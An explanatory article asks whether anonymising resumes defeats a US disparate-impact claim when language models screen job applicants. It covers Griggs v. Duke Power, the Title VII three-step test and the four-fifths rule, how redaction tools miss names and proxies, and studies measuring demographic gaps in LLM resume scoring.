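# Does anonymising resumes satisfy disparate-impact law when AI screens job applicants?

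## The legal test and the screening tool

Resume redaction, also called anonymisation or de-identification, means removing from a job application the details that state or nearly state who the applicant is: name, gender, nationality and photograph. Employers do it so that whoever assesses the application, whether a recruiter or a language model, cannot react to those details. Disparate impact is a doctrine of American employment law that concerns the results of hiring. An employer can be liable for a practice that never mentions race or sex if the practice excludes one group much more than another and the employer cannot justify it. Nobody has to prove that the employer meant harm.

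Redacting every resume does not by itself answer a disparate-impact claim, though it may help. Redaction controls only the information that goes into a screen, and the legal test concerns which applicants the screen selects.

The main federal statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Separate statutes cover age and disability. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces all of them.

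### What goes into the screener and what comes out

Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* divides hiring into four stages, which are finding candidates, screening them, interviewing, and choosing. Software is used mainly for screening. A person usually makes the final decision, but from a pool that the software has already narrowed and ranked, so a person may never review an applicant who is screened out.

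Older screening tools learned from an employer's own records. The vendor fed in the resumes of current staff along with data such as their sales figures, and the system worked out which words successful employees tended to use. A language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more of it, doesn't need those records. The employer writes instructions in ordinary English. *ConFit v3* (2026), a research system for matching resumes to jobs, includes a typical prompt, which contains a job description, a numbered batch of resumes and some hiring rules. The model's instructions are to summarise the job, analyse each resume, compare the candidates and output only their numbers, ordered from best fit to worst. The rules cover criteria such as degree level, professional licences and technical skills, and candidates should rank lower the more mandatory criteria they miss.

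In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on two kinds of output other than a ranking. In one set-up, the model scored each resume from 1 to 100 against the job description, and the top scorers made the shortlist. In the other, it compared two resumes side by side and answered A, B or tie. An employer can turn any score into a pass or fail by choosing a cut-off.

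Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many real systems do not allow ties, because the employer wants a definite top ten or top fifty. When two candidates have the same relevant qualifications, the model must still rank one above the other. The ranking could then depend on chance, the order of the resumes, or a detail in the text that has no bearing on the job.

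Castleman and colleagues say that business secrecy makes it hard to get reliable statistics on how employers use AI in hiring. They repeat a figure of roughly 90% of employers using AI tools to filter or rank candidates, but qualify it with "allegedly". They also suspect that many government agencies and smaller companies use general-purpose models without adapting them to hiring.

Before any of this, a clerk or software redacts the direct identifiers, and the remaining text goes into the prompt. How much remains varies. Tan and colleagues describe the conventional version, which removes names and similar items but leaves languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a screening framework tested on 1,655 Japanese resumes, kept only two of the ten categories of information in each resume, the position and the applicant's written answers. It dropped even the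 university. The other categories were removed because they were considered irrelevant to the quality of the resume, and fairness was not the stated reason. The model still received what applicants wrote about their motives and strengths.

In both versions redaction changes the input and nothing else. The model, the instructions and the cut-off stay as they were.

### Treatment and impact

An employer who rejects an application because the applicant's name sounds Black commits disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination based on a protected characteristic. Title VII expressly forbids it. Redaction suits this problem well because neither a recruiter nor a model can react to a name that has been removed. The Brookings brief, drawing on a survey of 18 vendors of hiring assessments, found that vendors typically address disparate treatment this way, by keeping race and gender out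 of the model's inputs.

The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a guidance document that the agency has since taken off its website, gives an example of disparate impact. An employer requires every applicant to pass a physical agility test, and the test disproportionately screens out women. Even though the employer singled nobody out, it has broken the law if the test is not properly related to the job.

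The words "disparate impact" do not appear in the 1964 Act. The doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), whose facts closely resemble the screening of anonymised resumes.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

Duke Power's generating station at Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees when the suit began, 14 of them Black. Until Title VII took effect in July 1965, the company openly kept its Black workers in the Labor Department. The highest-paid job there paid less than the lowest-paid job in the other four departments, where everyone was white.

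In 1955 the company began requiring a high school education for a first assignment to any department except Labor. When it gave up its open colour bar in 1965, it extended the diploma rule to anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees outside Labor to score satisfactorily on two aptitude tests. That September it began to let existing staff without a diploma move up by passing two tests, the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which is supposed to measure general intelligence, and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of those graduates would have failed.

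Thirteen of the Black employees sued, and the trial court dismissed the case. The Court of Appeals agreed with the company about the diploma and the tests. It found no discriminatory purpose behind them and noted that the company had applied them alike to white and Black workers. The timing looks damning to a modern reader, and Scherer, King and Mrkonich, in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, think the company probably did intend the exclusion. The Supreme Court did not base its decision on intent. It left the lower court's finding in place and mentioned in the company's favour that Duke Power paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back for high school training.

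The Court ruled against the company anyway, for two reasons. The first was the effect of the requirements. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a battery that included the same two tests. The Court traced the difference to the inferior, segregated schools Black workers had attended.

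The requirements also lacked any link to the work. Duke Power had adopted them without studying whether they predicted performance, and a vice president testified that the company had judged they would improve the workforce overall. White employees hired before the diploma rule who could not have met it continued to do their jobs satisfactorily and win promotions. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the Act covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that good intent does not excuse them. The employer has to show that a requirement has a "manifest relationship" to the job.

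Duke Power also argued that its tests were lawful because Title VII expressly permits "professionally developed" ability tests, an argument hiring-software vendors may also make. The Court accepted the EEOC's reading that only job-related tests qualify, so a test is not lawful merely because experts wrote it. The Court also said that employers need not hire less qualified applicants and that Congress had not promised anyone a job for belonging to a minority.

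A high school diploma requirement is facially neutral, meaning that it does not mention race or any other protected characteristic. But a white man in North Carolina was nearly three times as likely as a Black man to have a diploma. If Duke Power had removed names and race from its files, a clerk would still have sent workers without a diploma back to Labor, and the outcomes would have been the same. The rule already worked like a fully redacted screen, applying one criterion to every file without using race, and the Court still found a violation.

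The parallel has limits. Duke Power's rule was a single line that anyone could read, and it had an enormous effect. A language model may respond to many small cues that no one chose, each with a slight effect, so a rejected applicant will find it much harder to show what happened. The Court also said the company had formerly reserved the jobs at issue for white workers, so a lawyer could try to limit the case to employers with a similar history. But the statute Congress passed twenty years later contains no such condition.

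### The three steps in the statute

After *Griggs* the courts settled on a three-stage order of proof, which Scherer and colleagues trace to a 1975 case, *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*. Then in 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court lightened the employer's load in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. From then on the employer had only to produce evidence of a business reason, and the worker had to persuade the court that the reason failed. Congress responded in 1991 by writing the test into Title VII. It now stands in the U.S. Code at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k), and it runs in this order:

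1. The complaining party demonstrates that a particular practice of the employer "causes a disparate impact" along lines of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it cannot, it loses.
3. If it can, the complaining party may still win by demonstrating an alternative employment practice that the employer "refuses to adopt".

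In Title VII, to "demonstrate" means to carry the burden of persuasion as well as production, so the employer must once again prove its justification, not merely offer one. The statute does not define what counts as an alternative, but refers back to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The Supreme Court's summary in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is more usable. It requires the alternative to have less disparate impact and serve the employer's legitimate needs.

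The complaining party must normally show that each practice it challenges causes a disparate impact, but if the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the whole process counts as one practice. This exception could matter a great deal when a redaction filter, a prompt, a model and a cut-off act together. If the employer shows that a practice does not cause the disparity, it does not have to justify that practice. Business necessity is not a defence to a claim of intentional discrimination.

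In 2026 the Justice Department adopted a narrower reading of the whole test, but that reading is not legally binding (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*).

Under the EEOC's 2023 guidance, a language model's ranking almost certainly counts as an employment practice if an employer uses it to make or inform hiring decisions. The guidance also warned employers that they may be responsible for a vendor's tool as well as their own. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC when it issued the guidance, agrees in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, and argues that the long-standing question of whether a device measures what the job requires still fits machine-scored resumes. Scherer and colleagues, however, argue that the rules developed around paper-and-pencil tests and fit badly with tools that work from a candidate's history,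 especially when no one can tell how the tool reached its score. Both can be right, because the question applies readily to these tools but the answer is hard to prove.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

To show a disparate impact someone has to count. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass the screen, and the impact ratio compares one group's rate with that of the most successful group:

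Selection rate = applicants from the group who pass ÷ all applicants from the group

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Under the EEOC's 1978 Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. If the census figures in *Griggs* had been pass rates, the diploma rule would have had an impact ratio of 0.12 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.35. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very small numbers. The rule may not last. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the Guidelines had gone to the White House for review. Title VII itself contains no numerical threshold, so a plaintiff could still compare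 selection rates without the Guidelines.

Neither formula has a term for what the screener knew about the applicants. Redaction can change an impact ratio only by changing who passes.

Removing identifiers could help the employer at the first of the statute's three steps, the showing of impact, by narrowing the gap in selection rates, but only to the extent that names and other identifiers were causing the gap. At the second step, the employer must prove that its criteria are job-related, so it must defend its use of whatever information remains on the resume. Removing a name does not show that a hobby or a turn of phrase predicts good work. At the third step, which concerns alternatives, a plaintiff might propose redaction to an employer who does not yet redact, while an employer who already does will have to explain why it did not go further.

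## What redaction removes and what still reveals group membership

How well redaction hides an applicant's group depends on how reliably the tool finds identifiers and how much the rest of the resume reveals.

### How a redaction tool works

A redaction tool extracts a resume's text, finds the identifiers, and deletes, masks or rewrites them. The simplest way to find them is to use pattern rules, which match text of a fixed shape, such as an e-mail address or phone number. A tool can also search for details the employer already holds, such as the name the applicant typed into the application form. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) tested these two methods together on 100 documents containing 900 personal details. They caught 800, including every phone number, address and date of birth, but missed all 100 names of references, which are not on file and have no fixed shape. Three designs that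 added a trained model, which classifies words by their context, caught all 900.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a model of this kind. It labels every word, or fragment of a word, as either background or one of eight types of private information: names, addresses, e-mails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and passwords. A second step picks the most plausible sequence of labels, so a three-word name comes out as one item. Gender, nationality and college are not on the list, and users must train the model further to change it, according to *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026).

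Tools built for hiring have longer lists of details to remove. Greenhouse, a recruitment software company, offers a redaction add-on called MeVitae that can remove 29 items, including photographs, age, religion, disability, hobbies, universities and past employers. The employer chooses which to remove, and the software covers them with X's and black highlighting in a copy of the resume. Affinda's similar tool is set by default to remove too much rather than too little, but customers can switch off any field. Workable's *How can I interact with an anonymized candidate profile* describes a much lighter version, which hides the name, photograph, social profiles, address and phone number but always shows the initials. Some employers don't use software. SHRM's *Can Blind Hiring Improve Workplace Diversity* describes a museum association that asked applicants to leave out their name, address, college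 and graduation date. An employer that says it "anonymises resumes" could mean any of these.

Less commonly, the tool rewrites a revealing word as a neutral one, so that "salesman" and "saleswoman" both become "salesperson". This preserves information about the job that a black bar would hide.

### What the tools miss

Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, audited a tool they had built for a Dutch academic jobs platform. The tool removes names, contact details, birth dates and national identifiers from CVs, then suggests an order in which to read them. On 300 synthetic CVs whose contents were known, it removed every e-mail address, 87.9% of phone numbers and 92.3% of surnames. One reason it missed names was that a middle initial, as in "Ada K. Lovelace", prevented it from detecting the name at all. Fixing that raised surname removal to 96.6%.

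Redaction tools do worse on messier documents. In California, prosecutors must make a first charging decision from police reports with race, skin colour and names removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested redaction tools on 1,067 real police reports and counted a report as a failure if even one name survived. Microsoft's Presidio failed on 71.3% of them and Privacy Filter on 66.6%. The researchers' own tool, which uses a large language model, failed on 2.1%. Police reports are long and mention many people, so these rates would probably be lower for two-page resumes.

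Redaction tools may miss some groups' names more often than others. Some names are also ordinary words or places, such as May, Brown and Jordan, and naming customs vary between cultures. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) cites earlier research that found demographic bias in the performance of many name-detection tools. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter is more likely to miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, and that it does not guarantee anonymity. If a tool misses unfamiliar names more often, the names left on resumes will belong disproportionately to minority applicants, whom redaction is supposed to protect.

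How recruiters use the tool can also reveal group membership. Teamtailor's *Anonymize candidate profiles to reduce unconscious bias* explains that a recruiter sharing a masked profile can choose to attach the candidate's other documents, which the software does not redact. That option is off by default and carries a warning.

### Proxies

Even a redaction tool that found every item on its list would leave everything else in the resume. Resumes contain many proxies, which are features that predict a protected characteristic without being one themselves. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* gives the standard American example, the ZIP code, which can stand in for race because neighbourhoods remain segregated. Surnames and language preference can also indicate race or national origin. To hint at a candidate's race and gender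 without relying on a name, Castleman and colleagues added an award or a role in an organisation to the end of the resume.

Some proxies for group membership have their own field, which a rule can delete. Others are spread through sentences, and Chen and Xiao (2026) point out in *Beyond the Name* that the only sure way to remove these is to cut the whole passage.

| What remains | Trait it can signal | Can a rule remove it? |
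|---|---|---|
| Postcode or home town | Race, national origin | Yes, along with the address |
| College | Race or sex, if it is a historically Black or women's college | Yes, though some employers want to keep it |
| Languages | National origin, ethnicity | Yes, if listed separately; harder if mentioned under a job |
| Clubs, fraternities and awards | Sex, race, religion | Partly; the names often appear mid-sentence |
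| Volunteering and hobbies | Sex, ethnicity, religion | Yes, by cutting the section |
| Graduation year and length of experience | Age | Dates, yes; a long list of jobs still shows a long career |
| Career gaps | Sex or disability, if the cause was childcare or illness | Yes, by removing dates, which also hides experience |
| Word choice | Sex, national origin | No |

Several of these items are also evidence of the applicant's ability to do the job. Mohammadi and colleagues left the names of institutions in place because they help predict relevance, and a translator's languages are the main qualification. Deleting every proxy would therefore remove some information the employer legitimately wants.

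Walia and colleagues had a language model rate 1,445 police reports for many kinds of racial clues, then trained a statistical model on the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was white. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it correctly ranks two reports drawn at random, one from each group. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.821 with all the clues and 0.702 without the ones that California requires prosecutors to redact. Also removing location and further physical descriptions, such as hairstyle, lowered it to 0.627. The study simulated perfect redaction by leaving out ratings, and nobody has shown that the same figures hold for resumes. Still, it shows that a tool can comply fully with a redaction rule and leave much of the racial signal in place.

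### How a blind score can differ between groups

Call the redacted text R and the score that the tool gives it f(R). The applicant's race or sex does not appear in the formula, so two identical redacted texts get the same score whoever wrote them. The average score for a group, however, also depends on what its members' resumes tend to contain:

Average score of group A = the sum, over every possible text r, of f(r) × the share of group A's resumes that read r

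For group B, f(r) is the same, but the averages can differ whenever R is distributed differently in the two groups. They may still be equal if the tool gives no weight to the parts that differ or if the differences cancel out.

If f is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a group's average score is its selection rate. The diploma rule in *Griggs* fits this form, with 1 for a diploma and 0 for none. Like that rule, a language model can produce a gap between racial groups without inferring anyone's race.

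Recoverability, meaning how accurately a person or model can infer the trait from the redacted text, limits the gap in selection rates between groups. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the tool scores each resume separately. If the best possible classifier guesses the group correctly with probability p, the selection rates can differ by at most 2p − 1. At p = 0.5, which is chance, the gap must be zero. Even at p = 0.6, the gap can be as large as 20 percentage points. Selection rates of 30% and 10%, for example, would give an impact ratio of 0.33, far below four-fifths.

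Classifiers can do much better than 60% because weak cues add up. The strength of a cue is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common it is in one group than in the other. A hobby that appears on 10% of women's resumes and 5% of men's has a likelihood ratio of 2. Start with even odds that an applicant is a woman, and suppose that her resume has three independent cues with ratios of 2, 3 and 2.5:

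1 × 2 × 3 × 2.5 = 15

The odds are now 15 to 1, or about 94%. On its own, none of the three would have taken the probability above 75%.

The example somewhat overstates how well the method works. Cues on a real resume often overlap, and multiplying their ratios counts the shared information twice. For instance, someone who lists Spanish may also list a Hispanic professional society. The result also depends on the makeup of the applicant pool. If only one applicant in ten is a woman, the same three cues give odds of 15 to 9, or about 63%. Many resumes will contain none of the three cues, but a resume has hundreds of words, and a trained classifier can use all of them.

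### Learning from past decisions

The gap can grow when a tool learns from an employer's own hiring records. Suppose past recruiters gave men an unjustified 10-point bonus. Rugby is irrelevant to the job, but 80% of past applicants who listed it were men, compared with 40% of those who did not. If the training data include the applicant's sex, the model can fit the records by giving 10 points for being male and nothing for rugby. Without the sex column, it can't do this. Rugby players received 8 bonus points on average and everyone else received 4, so the model that best fits the remaining data gives rugby 4 points.

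Removing gender shrinks the unfair bonus for men but does not eliminate it, because the model can still reward rugby as a proxy, and women who play rugby now get the bonus too. With more proxies, the model can reconstruct more of the bonus. *Study of the influence of a biased database on the prediction* (2025), a simulation, favoured anonymising CVs, but found that when the remaining variables correlated too strongly with the removed trait, the algorithms made nearly the same predictions as ones trained on the complete data.

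*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters story based on accounts from five people familiar with the project, reports that Amazon ran into this problem. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past resumes. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. The models had learned from ten years of applications, mostly from men, and by 2015 Amazon realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

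Amazon's system did not take gender as an explicit input, but it marked down graduates of two women's colleges and resumes containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but sources said the system could still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

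The episode illustrates well how hard it is to delete proxies one at a time, but it is weaker evidence that redaction fails than people often claim. Reuters published no measurements, and bias was only one reason Amazon closed the project, since the tool also recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

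A general-purpose language model working from a prompt hasn't learned the habits of an employer's own recruiters, but it may still have learned associations from its training text. The Leadership Conference notes that in large collections of internet text, "computer programmer" tends to appear closer to "man" and "homemaker" closer to "woman".

### Recovering gender after redaction

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, removed gendered information from resumes on a large scale, as Amazon had tried to do by hand. They had 709,000 resumes from applicants to eight American IT firms, with each applicant's self-reported gender. Men and women often have different occupations, which would make gender too easy to guess, so the researchers paired each man with a woman who had the same degree and field, similar skills, and experience within two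 years of his. That left 348,000 resumes. They then removed the gendered information in stages and trained classifiers to guess each applicant's gender from what remained.

| What the researchers removed | Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, e-mails and web links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
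| The same items | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most revealing words | BigBird | 0.78 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing words | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing words | BigBird | 0.54 |

BigBird is a neural language model that uses context and style as well as vocabulary. Switching to it more than cancelled the benefit of removing gendered words and hobbies, so redaction that looks adequate against a simple classifier may fail against a better one. Removing hobbies, which many employers would try early on, made almost no difference. Words that indicated a male applicant included "eagle", "scout", "forklift" and "married", while those that indicated a female applicant included "ballet", "receptionist" and "volunteered".

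For the last three rows, the researchers deleted words from the test resumes without retraining BigBird. A classifier trained on the stripped text might have found other clues, so group membership could be easier to recover than these results indicate.

Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a screening model to predict which applicants got a callback. They could lower the AUC for predicting gender to about 0.7 without hurting the screening model. Beyond that its performance fell, and it was useless by the time gender was undetectable. This doesn't establish a hard limit on redaction, because performance was measured by agreement with recruiters' past decisions. If those recruiters favoured men, some of the drop came from removing their bias, and the study can't show how much.

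Applicants now often have a language model write their resumes, and the model can introduce gender cues. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, half male and half female, half German and half Turkish. They asked several models to write a resume in German for every combination, 1,200 per model. For each profile, only the name varied. They then deleted the names and personal details, made gendered job titles neutral, and trained a simple word-based classifier to guess which kind of name the model had been given. They tested the classifier on profiles it had not seen.

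| Model that wrote the resumes | Gender: accuracy | Gender: AUC | Ethnicity: accuracy | Ethnicity: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.825 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.521 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.670 | 0.754 | 0.500 | 0.503 |

The strongest clue to gender was "Fachkraft", a neutral German word for a skilled worker or specialist, which the models used more when writing for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use "Fachmann". The neutralising step had replaced "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" with a single combined form that could still be told apart from "Fachkraft". A rule that merged all three words would have removed the clue, but someone would have had to notice it before writing the rule.

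Predictions of ethnicity were close to chance, though slightly better for the largest Qwen model, with an AUC of 0.579. This is good evidence that these models did not write very differently for Turkish and German names, at least in ways that a word count can detect. It is weak evidence about real Turkish-German applicants, because the study gave every name the same underlying profiles, while real applicants differ in the schools, languages and associations they list.

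Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants leave their names out when they ask a model to write for them. An employer cannot enforce this, and redacting the name afterward does not help because it has already influenced the wording. A classifier trained to detect gender will use "Fachkraft" as a signal, but women are disadvantaged only if the screening model also scores the word lower, which the study did not test.

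## Whether redacted resumes still lead to unequal selection

A screening model might be able to infer an applicant's sex from a redacted resume and still score men and women alike. How accurately sex can be inferred only limits how large the gap between groups can be. To learn whether a gap exists, researchers have to look at the scores and shortlists.

Two 2026 studies found that models can often recover an applicant's background from a redacted resume, but their results differ on whether this changes who gets selected.

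### A test in Singapore

Tan and colleagues ran a counterfactual test, which changes only the demographic cues in a resume and checks whether the tool's output changes. They used 100 job advertisements in Singapore, covering 20 occupations, and left out any that asked for a particular language or ethnicity. For each job, a language model wrote one neutral resume with small weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, so that scores could go up as well as down. The researchers then added a section listing languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies, with five versions for each of eight groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women). This gave 4,000 variants plus the 100 neutral originals.

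The cues were deliberate stereotypes. For example, one Chinese man spoke Mandarin, led the robotics club and built his own PCs, and one Indian woman spoke Tamil, danced Bharatanatyam and sewed traditional outfits.

The models identified the groups almost perfectly. The measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model labels people wrongly or misses members of a group. F1 ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender, depending on the model. Thirty-two human volunteers did about as well once they had seen every cue. The researchers also took the cues away one type at a time, with these results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

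| Cues left on the resume | Ethnicity: F1 | Gender: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four types | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages only | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

The experiment didn't test whether deleting only the languages line would hide ethnicity, because it always removed languages after the other cues. For example, no resume mentioned volunteering at a mosque but left out Malay.

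In the side-by-side test of selection decisions, the model compared each variant with the neutral resume for the same job twice, once in each position, and could call a tie. A win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so a model that favoured neither resume would average 0.5. In occupations with a balance of men and women, Chinese variants averaged 0.648, Caucasian 0.608, Malay 0.593 and Indian 0.580. The gaps were narrower in male-dominated and female-dominated occupations, but Chinese variants still scored highest and Caucasian second.

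All of these averages are above 0.5, meaning that a resume with the extra section tended to beat one without it, whichever group the section suggested. Listing hobbies and languages helped Malay and Indian applicants, but less than it helped Chinese applicants. The relevant measure is therefore the gap between groups. In the average model, the most successful of the eight groups had a win rate 6.5 percentage points above the least successful.

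In the other set-up, the model scored each resume alone, and Tan and colleagues counted the share of jobs for which a group had at least one resume with the top score. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6.3 percentage points. A gap of a given size produces a lower impact ratio when top scores are rarer. With Mistral Small, groups reached the top score in 67.2% of jobs on average and the gap was 8.5 points, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.88. With Qwen3 8B, the gap was only 3.6 points, but groups reached the top score in just 11.1% of jobs on average, so the ratio must lie between 0.68 and 0.76, below four-fifths. These figures are only rough equivalents of impact ratios, since each group had five chances per job.

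Chinese men ranked first overall, both when the models scored resumes singly and when they compared them side by side. Indian candidates ranked lowest in the comparisons, and Malay women ranked lowest in the scoring. Men outranked women in all four ethnic groups in the scoring, but only among Chinese and Caucasian candidates in the comparisons. Asking for a short explanation before the verdict made some models fairer and others less fair.

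One objection is that a robotics club may indicate ability. Tan and colleagues reply that the ethnic ordering was similar across types of occupation, and they ran a further test in which only the languages line differed. The resume with the Chinese-associated languages won most often in all four models they tried, beating the lowest group by between 0.8 points (Mistral Small) and 13.3 points (GPT-5 mini). This is their best evidence of an ethnic effect, but Mandarin is a useful skill in a country where about three-quarters of people are Chinese, whether or not the advertisement mentions it. The objection is stronger for gender. Fifteen of the 18 models put Chinese men first in gender-balanced jobs, but only four did so in female-dominated ones.

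Tan and colleagues caution that their figures measure how vulnerable models are to conspicuous cues, not how often models discriminate in real hiring. Real applicants rarely include four matching stereotypes in their resumes.

### A test in Sydney

Chen and Xiao designed their test to address the gap in the Singapore one by listing English as the only language on all 620 resumes. The cues to background appeared in sentences about community work, activities and interests. They wrote 20 base resumes for four professional occupations in Sydney, then made 31 versions of each. One version had no cues, and the other 30 suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, at three strengths from explicit to subtle.

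Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, correctly identified the background each resume was meant to suggest 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but their accuracy on subtle cues ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% depending on the model. Deleting the languages line from a resume therefore does not hide the applicant's ethnicity.

The effect on decisions was much harder to find. When the prompt forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever resume came first, and comparisons against an Anglo resume produced an apparent impact ratio of 0.39, which would be a severe disparity. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs equal, and the disparity vanished. Chen and Xiao conclude that the question's format had caused it.

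The paper also attributes another forced-choice result to a preference for complete resumes. A filled-in section with no ethnic content had a higher selection rate (0.648) than any of the ethnic versions (0.588 to 0.634). That preference would explain why every filled-in version did better than a blank one, but it does not obviously explain why neutral filler did better than ethnic filler. The difference between neutral and ethnic filler, up to six percentage points, is about the size of the gap in Singapore.

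The 0.39 figure is poor evidence that models are biased against minority applicants. But an employer whose screen doesn't allow ties could get a similar disparity, and people would still lose interviews as a result.

When the models scored resumes one at a time, the common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. A gap that small would usually have a negligible effect on selection, but it can matter when scores are close together. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points and the employer interviews the top 10% of Anglo applicants, a handicap of 0.13 points would cut another group's selection rate from 10% to about 9.8%, an impact ratio of 0.98. With a standard deviation of only 1 point, the same handicap would cut the rate to about 7.9%, a ratio of 0.79. Chen and Xiao did find that the models gave candidates scores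 that were close together.

### Why the two tests disagree

Forced choice cannot explain the Singapore result, because the Singapore prompt also allowed ties. The languages line on the resume is a more likely reason. It was enough on its own to change outcomes in Singapore, but the Sydney test held it constant and so could not have detected its effect.

The choice of models probably also matters. Tan and colleagues tested 18 models, mostly commercial, and found that the size of the gap varied about fourfold among them. Both studies included Qwen3 14B, which had one of the smaller gaps in Singapore, so its two results may not conflict. But small open models do not always have small gaps, since Gemma 3 12B had the largest.

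The Sydney candidates were also very good, each meeting every mandatory criterion and 80–90% of the desirable ones. Most models recommended shortlisting all of them, which left no disparity in selection to detect. Chen and Xiao acknowledge that their outcome measures were too coarse to separate a faint signal from noise. Their null result on shortlisting is therefore weak evidence that redacted resumes are safe, though the tight limit on average score differences is stronger evidence.

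The Singapore design has the opposite weakness. It could detect small effects across 100 jobs, but it changed languages, clubs and hobbies together. Outside the language-only test, its results therefore can't show whether a model reacted to ethnicity or to the content of the hobbies. That distinction matters less for disparate impact than for intentional discrimination. Neither study reproduces the legal test, which compares the share of actual applicants from each group who pass.

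Neither study shows whether the models' guesses about background affected outcomes. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) comes closer. The researchers added a line to anonymised resumes about belonging to a college's alumni tech network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory), and the models' decisions showed a bias. Differences in the colleges' prestige or region could also explain this, so the researchers used separate synthetic data to find the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to race, and suppressed it. The bias fell significantly, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the college and using it, although the colleges' reputations may still account for part of the effect.

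### Colleges and wording that redaction leaves in

Colleges are hard to redact because many employers want to see them. Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, took 400 pairs of real resumes and job descriptions and swapped in names and colleges to make 32,000 combinations. Twelve models rated each match from 1 to 10. The gender or race suggested by a name had no detectable effect on ratings from the newer GPT and Llama models. The type of college (Ivy League, historically Black, women's or lesser-known) affected ratings more often. The share of occupations with a college effect rose from 20% for Llama 3 to 40% for Llama 3.1.

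The effects were small, though. For Llama 3.1, the estimated difference between an Ivy League college and a women's or historically Black one was at most a few hundredths of a point on the ten-point scale, and where historically Black colleges made a difference, it was in their favour. For GPT-4o, the college made almost no difference. Iso and colleagues are right that bias can survive in the college field after names are removed, but they don't show that it would decide many applications.

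Wording may matter more. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) filled in each of 2,484 anonymised resumes twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, which redaction normally removes, and in descriptive phrases, which it normally leaves, such as "decisive" and technical lead for men or "empathetic" and people manager for women. Five models estimated a salary for each version, both as a regular recruiter and as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the estimates were 1% to 3% higher for the male version.

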